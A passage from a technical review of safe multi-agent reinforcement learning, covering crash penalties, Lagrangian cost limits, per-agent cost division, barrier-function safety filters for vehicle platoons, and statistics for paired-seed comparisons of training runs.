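where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of each step that the crash avoids. A learning algorithm that maximises return can discover this and learn to crash early.

A crash penalty discourages crashing only if it exceeds the total penalty a policy would otherwise accumulate over the remaining steps. In the shielded platoon, where the crash penalty is 100, an unshielded policy would gain by crashing at step 10 if it would otherwise lose more than 2 per step over the remaining 50 steps. In the task of Chu and colleagues, a vehicle whose gap is 20 m too long loses 400 per step, so a single penalty of 1,000 equals only two and a half such steps. Their description doesn't specify whether the 1,000 applies once or at every remaining step. A policy could learn to crash early if it applies once, but to avoid crashing if it applies at every step.

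A benchmark can avoid this problem by letting the episode continue after a violation, or by penalizing the policy for the steps that a crash cuts off. If the benchmark does neither, papers that use it should at least report average episode length, because unusually short episodes with good returns are a warning sign.

### A limit on a separate cost

With a penalty, the designer has to guess $p$. The alternative is to choose an acceptable level of cost and let training find the price. The team maximises its expected task reward $J_R$ while keeping its expected cost $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. The usual technique introduces a price $\lambda$ on cost, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

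$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

After each batch of episodes with average measured cost $\hat{C}$, the algorithm updates the price with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 0.15, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds such a multiplier to MAPPO. MACPO, another common baseline, instead searches for the best small change to each agent's policy that is predicted to respect the limit. Neither method guarantees that the trained policy meets the limit. Because the limit applies to the average cost, single episodes can far exceed it.

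Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, show how sensitive the result is to the penalty weight on cost. In one test, a battle in the computer game StarCraft, each agent controls one of eight units. The cost is the number of units lost, and surviving units normally count as lost too if any enemies remain at the end. The penalty weight here multiplies a standardised form of cost, so cost and reward count equally when it is 1.

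| Fixed price | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

With a cost weight of 5, the agents avoided combat. They received the worst possible cost only because the cost also counts units that survive an unfinished battle. If it had counted only units the enemy destroyed, running away could have looked perfectly safe.

### Speed-limited robots and unequal budgets

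Multi-agent MuJoCo, based on the MuJoCo physics simulator, splits the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. The robot earns reward mainly by moving forward, and the whole team incurs a cost for every step on which the body exceeds a speed limit, though no agent controls that speed alone. Benchmarks of this type report average reward and average cost per episode, with a default cost limit of 25.

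Shmueli and Shperberg used these tasks to test CA-MAMBA, which learns a simulator of the environment, called a *world model*, and trains its policies mostly on episodes that the world model generates. After one million interactions with the actual task, the averages over three training seeds (two for MACPO on the HalfCheetah) were:

| Robot | MACPO: reward / cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward / cost | CA-MAMBA: reward / cost |
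|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 268 / 0.2 | 439 / 0.1 | 1,836 / 17.4 |
| Ant, four agents | 374 / 0.3 | 562 / 0.3 | 1,574 / 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 207 / 0.0 | 791 / 0.2 | 2,527 / 16.6 |

The baselines appear very safe because, as Shmueli and Shperberg explain, their policies had not yet learned to move, and a robot that barely moves can't break a speed limit. CA-MAMBA's average cost is within the limit of 25 on every task, but at least one of its three runs on the two-agent Ant exceeded the limit. The mean cost across those three seeds is 17.4 and the standard deviation is 15.1, which is possible only if at least one run's cost was above 25.

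The comparison also depends on how long each method trains. When the baselines had ten million interactions and CA-MAMBA still had one million, MAPPO-Lagrangian overtook it on the four-agent Ant, with a reward of 1,866 against 1,574, but not on the other two robots. MACPO stayed behind on all three. The effect is clearer in StarCraft, where the study compared the methods on 24 combinations of a battle and a cost limit. CA-MAMBA always had 100,000 interactions:

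| Interactions for MAPPO-Lagrangian | Result |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | CA-MAMBA has the lower cost in at least 23 of 24 combinations and the higher win rate in at least 22 |
| 1 million | CA-MAMBA has the lower cost in 14 and the higher win rate in 13 |
| 5 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian is ahead on both in 18 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses as the interaction budget grows, so a claim that one is better is incomplete without the number of interactions. Shmueli and Shperberg claim that CA-MAMBA saves interactions, and estimate that MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needs ten to twenty times as many to match it. This matters most when every interaction is slow or dangerous. For someone with a fast simulator and plenty of time, the last row may be the relevant one. Equal numbers of interactions also don't mean equal computation, since CA-MAMBA does a lot of additional training inside its world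 model.

A policy can look safer in episodes generated by a world model than it is in real ones. In 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked, the model underestimated the policy's safety cost. Its predictions were about a third too low in one StarCraft battle and on HalfCheetah. They therefore set the safety penalty using the cost measured in real episodes.

### Dividing a shared cost among agents

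Agents can learn from a team cost that a violation occurred, but not whose action caused it. Suppose three robots push a package towards a goal and it hits an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that pushed in a useful direction learn to push less, and the team may stop moving. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) try to solve this by penalizing each agent according to its influence on the violation.

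Their method writes the safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language in which every episode gets a margin. The margin is positive if the episode satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The cost of an episode is its worst violation. Say the package overlaps the forbidden zone by 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 cm on successive steps. Only new maxima count, so the steps cost 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap of 5. For each cost increase $\Delta c_t$, the algorithm then calculates how strongly a small change in each agent's action at that moment would have changed the margin of the episode. It turns these sensitivities into weights $w_{i,t}$ that add up to 1, and charges agent $i$ of $N$

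$$\tilde{c}_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}$$

With three agents, an increase of 3 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agents are assigned 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which still average 3. A Lagrange multiplier based on the undivided team cost sets the penalty per unit of cost.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

- In *transport*, three robots push a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles.
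- In *navigation*, four robots pass through two staggered gaps to a shared destination. They must stay close enough together that no link in the shortest network connecting them is longer than 3.325 m. Bumping into an obstacle is not a violation here, so "safe" refers only to staying connected.
- In *traffic*, six districts decide how many vehicles to let into a shared centre, which clogs up above about 8,786 vehicles.

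In transport and navigation, a violation neither reduces the reward nor ends the episode, which avoids both problems described above. The main measure for both tasks is *safe success*, the share of episodes in which the team reaches its goal without breaking the safety rule. The traffic task has no goal to reach, so the paper reports completed trips and the time the centre spends above its limit. Each method had six training seeds, the same number of simulated steps and the same starting situations for its test episodes. A later section examines this design.

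| Average over six seeds | MAPPO (ignores cost) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe success | 8.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Transport, two obstacles: safe success | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Transport, three obstacles: safe success | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Navigation: safe success | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Traffic: completed trips, MAPPO = 100 | 100 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 71.4 |
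| Traffic: time above the limit, MAPPO = 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

SafeDiSTL's results are strongest for transport with one obstacle, where it leads MAPPO-Lagrangian by 28.6 percentage points, almost seven times the standard error of the difference. In navigation, the lead is 11.1 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The abstract calls this an improvement of 11.1%, but relative to MAPPO-Lagrangian it is about a third. With three obstacles, both methods fail in more than 96% of episodes, and SafeDiSTL's lead of 1.3 points is only 1.3 standard errors, so six seeds are too few to tell which is better.

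The three-obstacle case also shows why safe success is a useful measure. MAPPO-Lagrangian reached the goal more often than SafeDiSTL (17.1% against 13.1%) and avoided the obstacles more often (21.2% against 17.4%), but it did both in the same episode less often. If the two outcomes were independent, MAPPO-Lagrangian would have achieved both in about 3.6% of episodes. It did so in 2.2%, which suggests that in many of its safe episodes the package never got far.

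In an additional experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a version of their method that divides the cost equally among the agents. With one obstacle, this version kept the package clear in 74.4% of episodes, more than twice MAPPO-Lagrangian's rate, but reached the goal in only 0.5%.

This equal-split version is also the best check on whether dividing the cost by influence causes the improvement, because it otherwise uses the same cost and type of network. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO differ in other ways too, such as training a separate network for each agent. The equal split did far worse than SafeDiSTL in navigation and in transport with one or two obstacles. In traffic, it completed more trips than SafeDiSTL (78.6 against 71.4 on the same scale), with almost the same time above the limit (0.5 against 0.3). So SafeDiSTL's advantage over the other methods in traffic probably comes from something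 else, perhaps from counting only the worst violation.

SafeDiSTL also needs information that its competitors don't use. It calculates each agent's influence from how each action changes the simulator's next state. Zheng and colleagues note that this information may be hard to obtain when robots and objects collide often, although extra simulation runs could provide an estimate.

### Filters based on barrier functions

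Penalties and cost limits act during training. A filter also acts while the policy drives. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is positive or zero when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is unsafe. The filter permits only actions under which

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to level off, and at zero it can't fall any further. If the policy's action breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

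Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control*, apply this to a platoon that includes human drivers. A car at speed $v$ with a gap $s$ to the car ahead is safe if $h = s - \tau v$ is not negative, with $\tau$ set to 0.3 seconds. If the car ahead drives at $v_{\text{ahead}}$, the condition limits the car's acceleration $u$ to

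$$u \le \frac{v_{\text{ahead}} - v + \gamma\,(s - \tau v)}{\tau}$$

In an example with $\gamma = 1$, a car travels at 15 metres per second behind another travelling at 12. With a gap of 20 m, the upper limit on acceleration is above 40, so the filter does nothing. With a gap of 6 m, the limit is −5, so the following car has to brake as hard as the model allows.

An automated car can't brake on behalf of the human driver behind it, but it can move forward and make room. To build this in, Zhou and colleagues give each human-driven car $i$ a stricter function,

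$$h_i^{\text{suf}} = h_i - \sum_{j} k\,h_j$$

where the sum covers the automated cars ahead of it within communication range and $k$ is 0.4. If an automated car accelerates, it uses up some of its own margin $h_j$, which raises $h_i^{\text{suf}}$. The human driver's margin thus becomes a shared task for all the automated cars in front. The filter also has to predict what the other drivers will do, so it adds an allowance for prediction error, based on the size of past errors.

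The test platoon has a lead vehicle and seven followers, of which the second and fourth are automated. The five controllers were tested in two emergencies and in ordinary traffic, where the lead vehicle's speed rises and falls smoothly. In the first emergency, a vehicle ahead of the automated cars brakes at 3 metres per second squared for 4 seconds. In the second, the human driver directly behind the second automated car accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared for 4.5 seconds.

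| Controller of the automated cars | Collision after braking ahead | Collision after acceleration behind | Average time gap (s) | Average speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car-following rule | No | Yes | 2.29 | 3.36 |
| Trained policy, no filter | Yes | Yes | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| Trained policy, each car filters alone | Not tested | Unclear | 2.34 | 3.48 |
| Trained policy, cooperative filter | Not tested | No | 2.21 | 3.69 |
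| The same with an allowance for prediction error | No | No | 2.10 | 3.83 |

The speed error is the average difference between each vehicle's speed and the leader's. The third row is unclear because the paper first states that this controller avoids a collision but lets the barrier function go negative, and then describes a collision under the same controller. Any conclusion about the value of cooperation depends heavily on this row, because it is the only one that separates the effect of filtering together from that of filtering alone.

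The trained policy without a filter crashed after the braking, but the plain car-following rule did not. The policy's reward included a safety term, $\log(\text{TTC}/4)$, whenever the time to collision (TTC) fell below four seconds. But during training, the lead vehicle's speed varied only slightly, with random disturbances of about 0.2 metres per second at each step, so the policy had little chance to learn about emergencies. Even a time to collision of half a second reduced the reward by only about 2 points per step. The result is good evidence that a filter helps in situations that training didn't cover, but it doesn't show how the filter compares with a policy trained on emergency braking.

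Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength and duration of each disturbance and mapped the combinations under which the platoon remained safe. The full method enlarged this safe region by nearly 100% for braking and nearly 70% for acceleration, compared with the unfiltered policy. Mapping the region is more informative than staging a single emergency because it shows where each controller fails.

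The full method has the largest speed error of the five, 21% above that of the unfiltered policy, although the paper describes the effect on ordinary driving as minimal. The paper reports no training seeds, so the filter's contribution to this increase can't be separated from chance differences between training runs.

The safety guarantee is also weaker than that of a certified shield. The condition for human-driven cars contains a slack term, which lets the filter violate the condition, with a penalty, when it can't satisfy all its constraints at once. The allowance for prediction error is meant to hold with 99% probability, but only for one prediction, and the controller makes a new one every tenth of a second. The 99% figure also depends on drivers behaving as they did in the data used to set the allowance, which may well not be true of drivers who accelerate suddenly and irrationally.

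### When the filter runs out of brakes

A barrier condition applies only to the next moment, so it can allow a car to enter a state in which braking can no longer prevent a crash. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 20 m away, and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.5 m to stop, so a crash is already inevitable. But the formula above, again with $\gamma = 1$, gives an upper limit on acceleration of about +1.7, so the filter would still let the car speed up. By the time the formula requires hard braking, the required deceleration exceeds what the brakes can deliver, and no permitted action remains.

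Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, address this problem with a filter that predicts at every step what would happen if all vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes. The filter uses the smallest safety margin in that prediction as its barrier function. In the example, that margin turns negative as soon as the gap drops below the stopping distance, so the filter would have slowed the car earlier. They prove that a safe action then always exists within the limits of the brakes and steering. The idea resembles the winning region of a shield.

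In simulations of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented all the collisions that the unfiltered policies caused. The older filters that Xu and colleagues tested either allowed collisions, lost their guarantee, or resorted to full braking far more often. Xu and colleagues also ran their policies in recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles over 115 km. The policies caused no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

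Xu and colleagues state that the proof assumes vehicles move exactly as the model predicts, and that it guarantees safety only at the moments when the controller takes a measurement. It also requires all automated vehicles to cooperate and exchange their positions and routes reliably and without delay. The 14% partly reflects this cooperation, since human drivers in a roundabout can't broadcast their plans to each other.

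### From simulation to small vehicles

All of these results come from simulation, and Zheng and colleagues name the lack of tests on real robots as a limitation of their work. Miniature cars on a laboratory track can be used to check some of the assumptions, with little damage if they crash. These cars have real radio delays, noisy sensors and motors that respond late. Delay alone can make a filter unreliable. If the gap between two cars is closing at 10 metres per second and the latest position message is 0.2 seconds old, the true gap is 2 metres shorter than the gap the filter uses. For comparison, the safety margin in the mixed platoon is only 4.5 metres at 15 metres per second.

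A test with small-scale vehicles can't establish that full-size cars would be safe, since tyres, brakes and loads don't scale down in a simple way. These tests also usually include few drives, and thirty drives without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of almost 10%.

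## Paired training runs

Most simulated comparisons so far use three to six training runs per method. More runs would help but take more computing time. A less demanding option is to train both methods with the same seeds and compare them seed by seed. If a seed produces difficult traffic or poor initial weights, both methods should do worse, and the difference between them should vary less than either result alone. Pairing helps only to the extent that the two methods' results are correlated across seeds. It also leaves fewer degrees of freedom, and with three or four seeds this loss can outweigh the benefit.

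### Two estimates of the same difference

Suppose methods A and B each train three pairs of followers for the platoon, using seeds 1, 2 and 3, with these made-up returns:

| Seed | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −34 | 4 |
| 2 | −40 | −43 | 3 |
| 3 | −50 | −55 | 5 |
| Mean | −40 | −44 | 4 |

The estimated difference is 4 whether one averages first or subtracts first, but the standard error is much smaller when the analysis uses the three paired differences. It is then 0.58, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6.5, compared with 8.4 and an interval from −19 to 27 when the six runs are treated as unrelated.

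Write $A(s)$ and $B(s)$ for the scores of the two methods after training with seed $s$. The unpaired estimator uses separate seeds $s_i$ and $s'_i$ for the two methods, and the paired estimator uses the same seeds for both:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{unpaired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(s_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s'_i) \qquad\qquad \hat\Delta_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[A(s_i) - B(s_i)\big]$$

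Over many repeated studies, both average out at the true difference between the methods' means. To compare their variances, let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the two results for one seed deviate from their methods' means. The squared deviation of the difference is

$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$$

Averaged over all possible seeds, $a^2$ and $b^2$ become the variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and $ab$ becomes the covariance, which is positive if the methods tend to do well on the same seeds. With separate seeds, the covariance is zero. Dividing by the number of seeds gives

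$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{unpaired}}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{paired}}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

Pairing therefore reduces the variance of the mean difference by twice the covariance divided by $n$. In the platoon example, the variances are 100 and 111 and the covariance is 105, so the variance of a single difference is 1 with pairing and 211 without it. The formula also applies outside reinforcement learning. *FlowCred* (2026), for example, uses it to justify matched seeds when training video generators.

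The covariance can also be negative. If method B had produced the same three returns in the opposite order, −55 with seed 1 and −34 with seed 3, the means would be unchanged, but the paired interval would run from −47 to 55, more than twice as wide as the unpaired one.

Many papers don't calculate an interval for the difference. They plot each method's mean with its own interval, and readers check whether the two intervals overlap. Patterson and colleagues accept a gap between the intervals as evidence of a difference, but point out that this check misses many real differences that a paired test would find. They recommend plotting the difference with an interval around it. In their comparison of DQN with another algorithm, EQRC, on the hill-climbing car, the separate curves look nearly indistinguishable early in training, and the difference curve is clearer. An interval also shows how large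 the difference is, while a p-value can be tiny for a difference too small to matter.

### How many runs pairing can replace

The gain is easiest to read as a number of training runs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two methods' results across seeds, which is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. If the methods have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the unpaired variance is $2\sigma^2/n$ and the paired variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. A paired experiment with $r$ runs in total then has the same variance as an unpaired experiment with

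$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{r}{1-\rho}$$

runs, which is its *effective sample size*. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the value of every run, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Medical researchers use the same factor. *Geographic pair matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* derives it for trials with mothers and newborn children, in which the researchers match groups that live near each other.

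When the variances differ, the factor is smaller:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = r\cdot\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

When the two methods have different standard deviations, even a perfect correlation leaves a variance of $(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2$ in each difference, because the more variable method's results rise more on good seeds and fall more on bad ones. This matters for safety methods because some are designed to make results more consistent between runs.

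### A tax simulation with 22 shared seeds

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Udit Sharma tries the design on an economic simulator in which a government and 100 households all learn by reinforcement learning. One version of the government sets taxes and public spending, and the other can also pay every household a basic income. Both use the same learning algorithm, settings and length of training. Sharma trains both versions with the same 22 seeds for each of three government goals.

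| Government's goal | Correlation between versions: output per head | Correlation between versions: wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| High output | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| High output and low inequality | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Low inequality | 0.95 | 0.91 |

In the clearest example, basic income under the combined goal lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one household owns everything). The 95% interval is −0.052 to −0.027 in the paired analysis and −0.097 to 0.018 in the unpaired analysis, so only the paired interval excludes zero.

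Both intervals come from the same 44 runs in Sharma's experiment, so they have the same centre. An analyst who ignored the matching of seeds would report the unpaired interval. An experiment with separate seeds would have produced a different estimate as well as a wider interval. If the true effect is −0.039, the unpaired standard error implies that such an experiment would have detected it only about a quarter of the time.

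According to the simple formula, 44 paired runs with a correlation of 0.96 are equivalent to about 1,200 unpaired runs. The widths of the two published intervals imply about 900, probably because the two versions don't have exactly the same variance. Either number is far more than most laboratories could afford.

Sharma reports twelve comparisons across the three goals and four economic outcomes. Four of the paired intervals exclude zero (one only just), and none of the unpaired intervals do. The summary in the text slightly overstates these results. It describes lower income inequality under both goals that include inequality, but when low inequality is the only goal, the estimated effect on income inequality is slightly positive, with an interval of −0.021 to 0.026.

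Sharma proposes that the correlations are high because training settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, and the seed largely decides which one. In this explanation, adding a basic income changes the details within that regime. The data fit this. The difference in output between policies trained with the same seed was typically less than 15% of the difference between policies trained with different seeds. For wealth inequality, it was 50 to 70%.

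This makes the tax simulation a favourable case for pairing. Its two versions are the same algorithm with one extra option, whereas safety benchmarks often compare algorithms that learn in very different ways, such as CA-MAMBA, which uses a world model, and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which does not. Even with the same seed, two such algorithms may well reach unrelated outcomes. Sharma lists relying on one simulator and one type of change as a limitation.

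### The price of pairing

Sharma also writes that pairing with zero correlation is equivalent to independent evaluation "without loss of efficiency". That is true of the variance, but a confidence interval also depends on how well the experimenter knows the variance, and pairing makes the estimate of it less precise.

With $n$ seeds, the paired analysis estimates the spread from $n$ differences, which leaves $n-1$ *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. The unpaired analysis estimates it from all $2n$ runs and has $2n-2$. Pairing therefore halves the degrees of freedom, which increases the multiplier from Student's t. Sharma's formula for statistical power doesn't account for this increase because it uses the normal distribution, whose multiplier is 1.96 for any number of runs.

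The break-even correlation follows from setting the expected squared widths of the two intervals equal. Assuming equal variances, pairing gives the narrower interval when

$$t_{n-1}^2\,(1-\rho) < t_{2n-2}^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho > 1-\left(\frac{t_{2n-2}}{t_{n-1}}\right)^2$$

where $t_k$ is the 95% multiplier for $k$ degrees of freedom. The standard tables for Student's t give:

| Seeds | Multiplier, unpaired | Multiplier, paired | Extra width if the correlation is zero | Break-even correlation |
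|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.776 | 4.303 | 55% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.447 | 3.182 | 30% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.306 | 2.776 | 20% | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.228 | 2.571 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.101 | 2.262 | 8% | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.018 | 2.080 | 3% | 0.06 |

The exact thresholds depend somewhat on the criterion. Using average width instead of average squared width gives a threshold of about 0.53 for three seeds.

With Sharma's 22 seeds, the loss of degrees of freedom from pairing has a negligible effect. With the three seeds that Adalat and colleagues used for the contract shields, pairing would widen the interval unless the correlation is above 0.58. All six of Sharma's correlations are above that threshold, but nobody knows whether those of the platoon methods would be. *Power in pairs*, a study of gene-expression experiments, found that paired samples generally raised statistical power, except when only about 5%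 of subjects had paired samples and the subjects differed little to begin with. The researchers attributed this exception to lost degrees of freedom.

The experimenter has to choose the analysis beforehand, from knowledge of the task or from earlier runs. If they calculate both intervals and report the narrower one, that interval will contain the true difference less than 95% of the time. Three pairs are also too few to tell reliably whether the correlation is above 0.58.

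When two methods share seeds, the paired interval is the safe choice because it is valid whatever the correlation between their results. The unpaired interval is too wide if the correlation is positive, which is conservative and does little harm, but it is too narrow if the correlation is negative, which overstates the evidence.

### Why the same seed number may share very little

Two training runs can differ almost completely even when both record "seed 1". *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that many simulations draw all their random numbers from one central generator, and that reusing its seed guarantees an identical sequence of numbers. However, the same number may decide different events in the two runs.

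Suppose method A needs 10,000 random numbers for the initial weights of its networks, and method B, whose networks are larger, needs 12,000. The simulator then uses number 10,001 to decide whether the front car brakes in A's first episode and number 12,001 in B's, so the two methods face unrelated traffic from then on.

Patterson and colleagues describe this problem in a small navigation task with a random starting position. One of the two agents has an extra part in its network that predicts the next state. With a single global seed, the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two agents start in different places and see very different data. The comparison remains correct on average, but the pairing no longer cancels the effect of the random starting position. They fix this by giving the agent and the environment separate random number generators, so both agents start in the same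 place however many numbers their networks use.

Even with two generators, the environment's random numbers may differ between paired runs after an episode ends early. Suppose that in the smaller platoon, A's first episode lasts 60 steps and B's ends in a crash at step 23. If the front car uses one random number per step, the second episode begins with number 61 for A and number 24 for B. Reseeding the environment's generator at the start of each episode, with a seed that depends on the episode's number, gives the front car the same random numbers in both runs. In Brorholt and colleagues' platoon, the front car's actions depend only on its own speed and chance, so every method could then train behind a front car that drives the same way, at least until a follower hits it.

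Simulation researchers in other fields divide the randomness more finely. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) gives each kind of decision its own generator, such as one for whether a person gets infected and another for how long the incubation period lasts. The program turns each decision's name into a number and adds it to the user's single seed, so a decision that exists in both simulations gets the same stream even if one simulation contains extra decisions. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* proposes event-keyed hashing, which ties a random number to the event it decides rather than to its place in a queue. In the platoon, such an event might be "front car, episode 12, step 30".

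*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) suggests checking whether a command in a program uses random numbers by displaying the generator's state, running the command twice, and displaying the state again. If the state hasn't changed, the command probably draws no random numbers.

Each pair of runs should share an environment seed that no other pair uses. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which applies common random numbers to models of factories and call centres, uses a fresh seed for every pair because the standard error formula is valid only if the within-pair differences are independent. If all pairs of platoon runs had the same environment seed, the results would show only which method is better behind one particular lead driver.

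Pairing may help little even when both methods face identical traffic. If their networks have different shapes, the same agent seed gives them unrelated initial weights, so they share only the environment. Suppose that traffic accounts for a fifth of the variance between runs, and that initial weights and exploration account for the rest. If these effects are additive and both methods have the same variance, the correlation between their results can't exceed 0.2. According to the break-even table, pairing would then make the interval wider with three, five or six seeds. In *GzDRL*'s hovering-task experiment, changing only the training seed spread the learning curves widely, which suggests that randomness in the agent can account for a lot of the variance.

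### A protocol with 25 seeds

Sharing initial weights is easier when the methods have identical networks. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) compares five variants of one algorithm. The plain version is IPPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own. The others add corrections for how an agent's behaviour affects its own later learning, its teammates' learning, or both. For each seed from 0 to 24, all five variants draw their initial weights from the same generator state.

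Shcherbinin and colleagues conclude that differences at a given seed come from the corrections and not from "initialisation noise". The protocol does rule out differences in initial weights, but the variants can still differ in exploration, training data order and environment events unless the random generators for those are matched too. A difference on one seed therefore mixes the effect of the correction with the remaining randomness, and only averaging over seeds separates the two.

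Shcherbinin and colleagues also report the results for each variant separately, without paired differences, which loses much of the benefit of pairing the runs. In one task, three agents have to spread out over three landmarks. Plain IPPO averaged −22.02 with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the variant with both corrections averaged −21.80 with a standard deviation of 0.55. Shcherbinin and colleagues treat the variants as equal because the means differ by less than the standard deviations. But a mean of 25 runs is much more certain than any single run. From the published numbers, the unpaired interval for the difference of 0.22 runs from about −0.15 to 0.59. The paired interval would exclude zero if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.7, but readers can't check this. Either way, an improvement of 1% would hardly matter in practice.

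The same gap affects results that only record success or failure. In the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but risk more if the other doesn't, plain learning led to cooperation on 27 of 100 paired seeds, and the version with both corrections on 42. Only seeds on which the two methods had different outcomes are informative, and the published success rates don't show how many there were. If the corrections turned 15 failures into successes and no successes into failures, the p-value is 0.00006, the chance that 15 coins all land on the same side. If no seed succeeded under both methods, the corrections turned 42 failures into successes and 27 successes into failures, and the p-value is about 0.09.

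Pairing doesn't help when the average depends on one exceptional run. In a task where two cooks must pass ingredients across a counter, the variant that corrects only for teammates' learning had the highest mean return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for plain IPPO. A single seed with a return of 117 contributed 4.68 of the 4.77, and the median return was zero for every variant. Shcherbinin and colleagues call this signal fragile.

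### A recalculation for traffic lights

When results for individual seeds are published, anyone can repeat the analysis, and some reach a different conclusion. *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) trained controllers for the traffic lights at 16 intersections in Hangzhou. A language model designs the traffic scenarios for training, and the configurations differ in how they use the language model. The baseline, A2, gives it tightly structured instructions, and A8 gives it more freedom. A7 uses A2's instructions and also lets the language model shape the reward. The task has no separate safety cost, so the example concerns reward only.

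Each configuration ran with four seeds, and the score is the average return over the last 20 of 200 training episodes:

| Seed | A2 | A8 | A8 − A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 158.97 | 161.18 | 2.21 |
| 300 | 156.75 | 158.95 | 2.20 |
| 400 | 159.63 | 166.08 | 6.45 |
| 500 | 152.82 | 154.72 | 1.90 |
| Mean | 157.04 | 160.23 | 3.19 |

A8 beat the baseline, A2, on all four seeds. Wu nevertheless regards A8 as risky and writes of a "25% risk of degradation", because one of its four runs (seed 500, 154.72) is below A2's mean of 157.04. But A2 did even worse with that seed, and two of its own four runs are below its mean.

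The intervals below are recalculated from Wu's published returns and don't appear in the paper. The mean difference is 3.19. The four differences have a standard deviation of 2.18, so the standard error is 1.09, and multiplying it by 3.182 gives a paired 95% interval from about −0.3 to 6.7. The unpaired interval runs from about −4 to 10. Pairing halves the width, but the paired interval still just includes zero.

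This analysis is legitimate only if the seeds are really shared. Wu lists the same four seeds for every configuration and states that they control the random generators of Python and of the numerical and neural-network software. That software doesn't include the language model, which may answer the same request differently each time. The results suggest that runs with the same seed have a lot in common. A2, A7 and A8 all rank the four seeds in the same order, with 500 worst and 400 best, which would happen by chance only once in 576 times. The correlation between A2 and A8 is 0.93, far above the break-even value of 0.41 for four seeds. With only four pairs, however, the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.3 to almost 1.

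The gain from pairing also depends on the variances, as the formula for unequal variances predicts. A8's standard deviation is 4.73 and A2's is 3.07. Pairing them cuts the variance of the difference by 85%, which makes each paired run worth about seven unpaired ones. With equal variances, it would have been worth about fifteen. A7's correlation with A8 is 0.91, almost as high as A2's, but its standard deviation is only 1.20, so pairing A7 with A8 cuts the variance of the difference by only 43%.

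Four differences are very few for such a calculation. A8's biggest win, on seed 400, raises the average but widens the interval even more. Without that seed, the mean difference would fall to 2.10 and the interval would narrow to 1.7 to 2.5, which excludes zero. This doesn't justify dropping the seed, but an interval that becomes more favourable to A8 when A8's best result is removed is fragile. A test that counts only wins avoids this problem but is also inconclusive, because two equally good methods would produce four wins in the same direction one time in eight. A later section discusses how many training runs such comparisons need.

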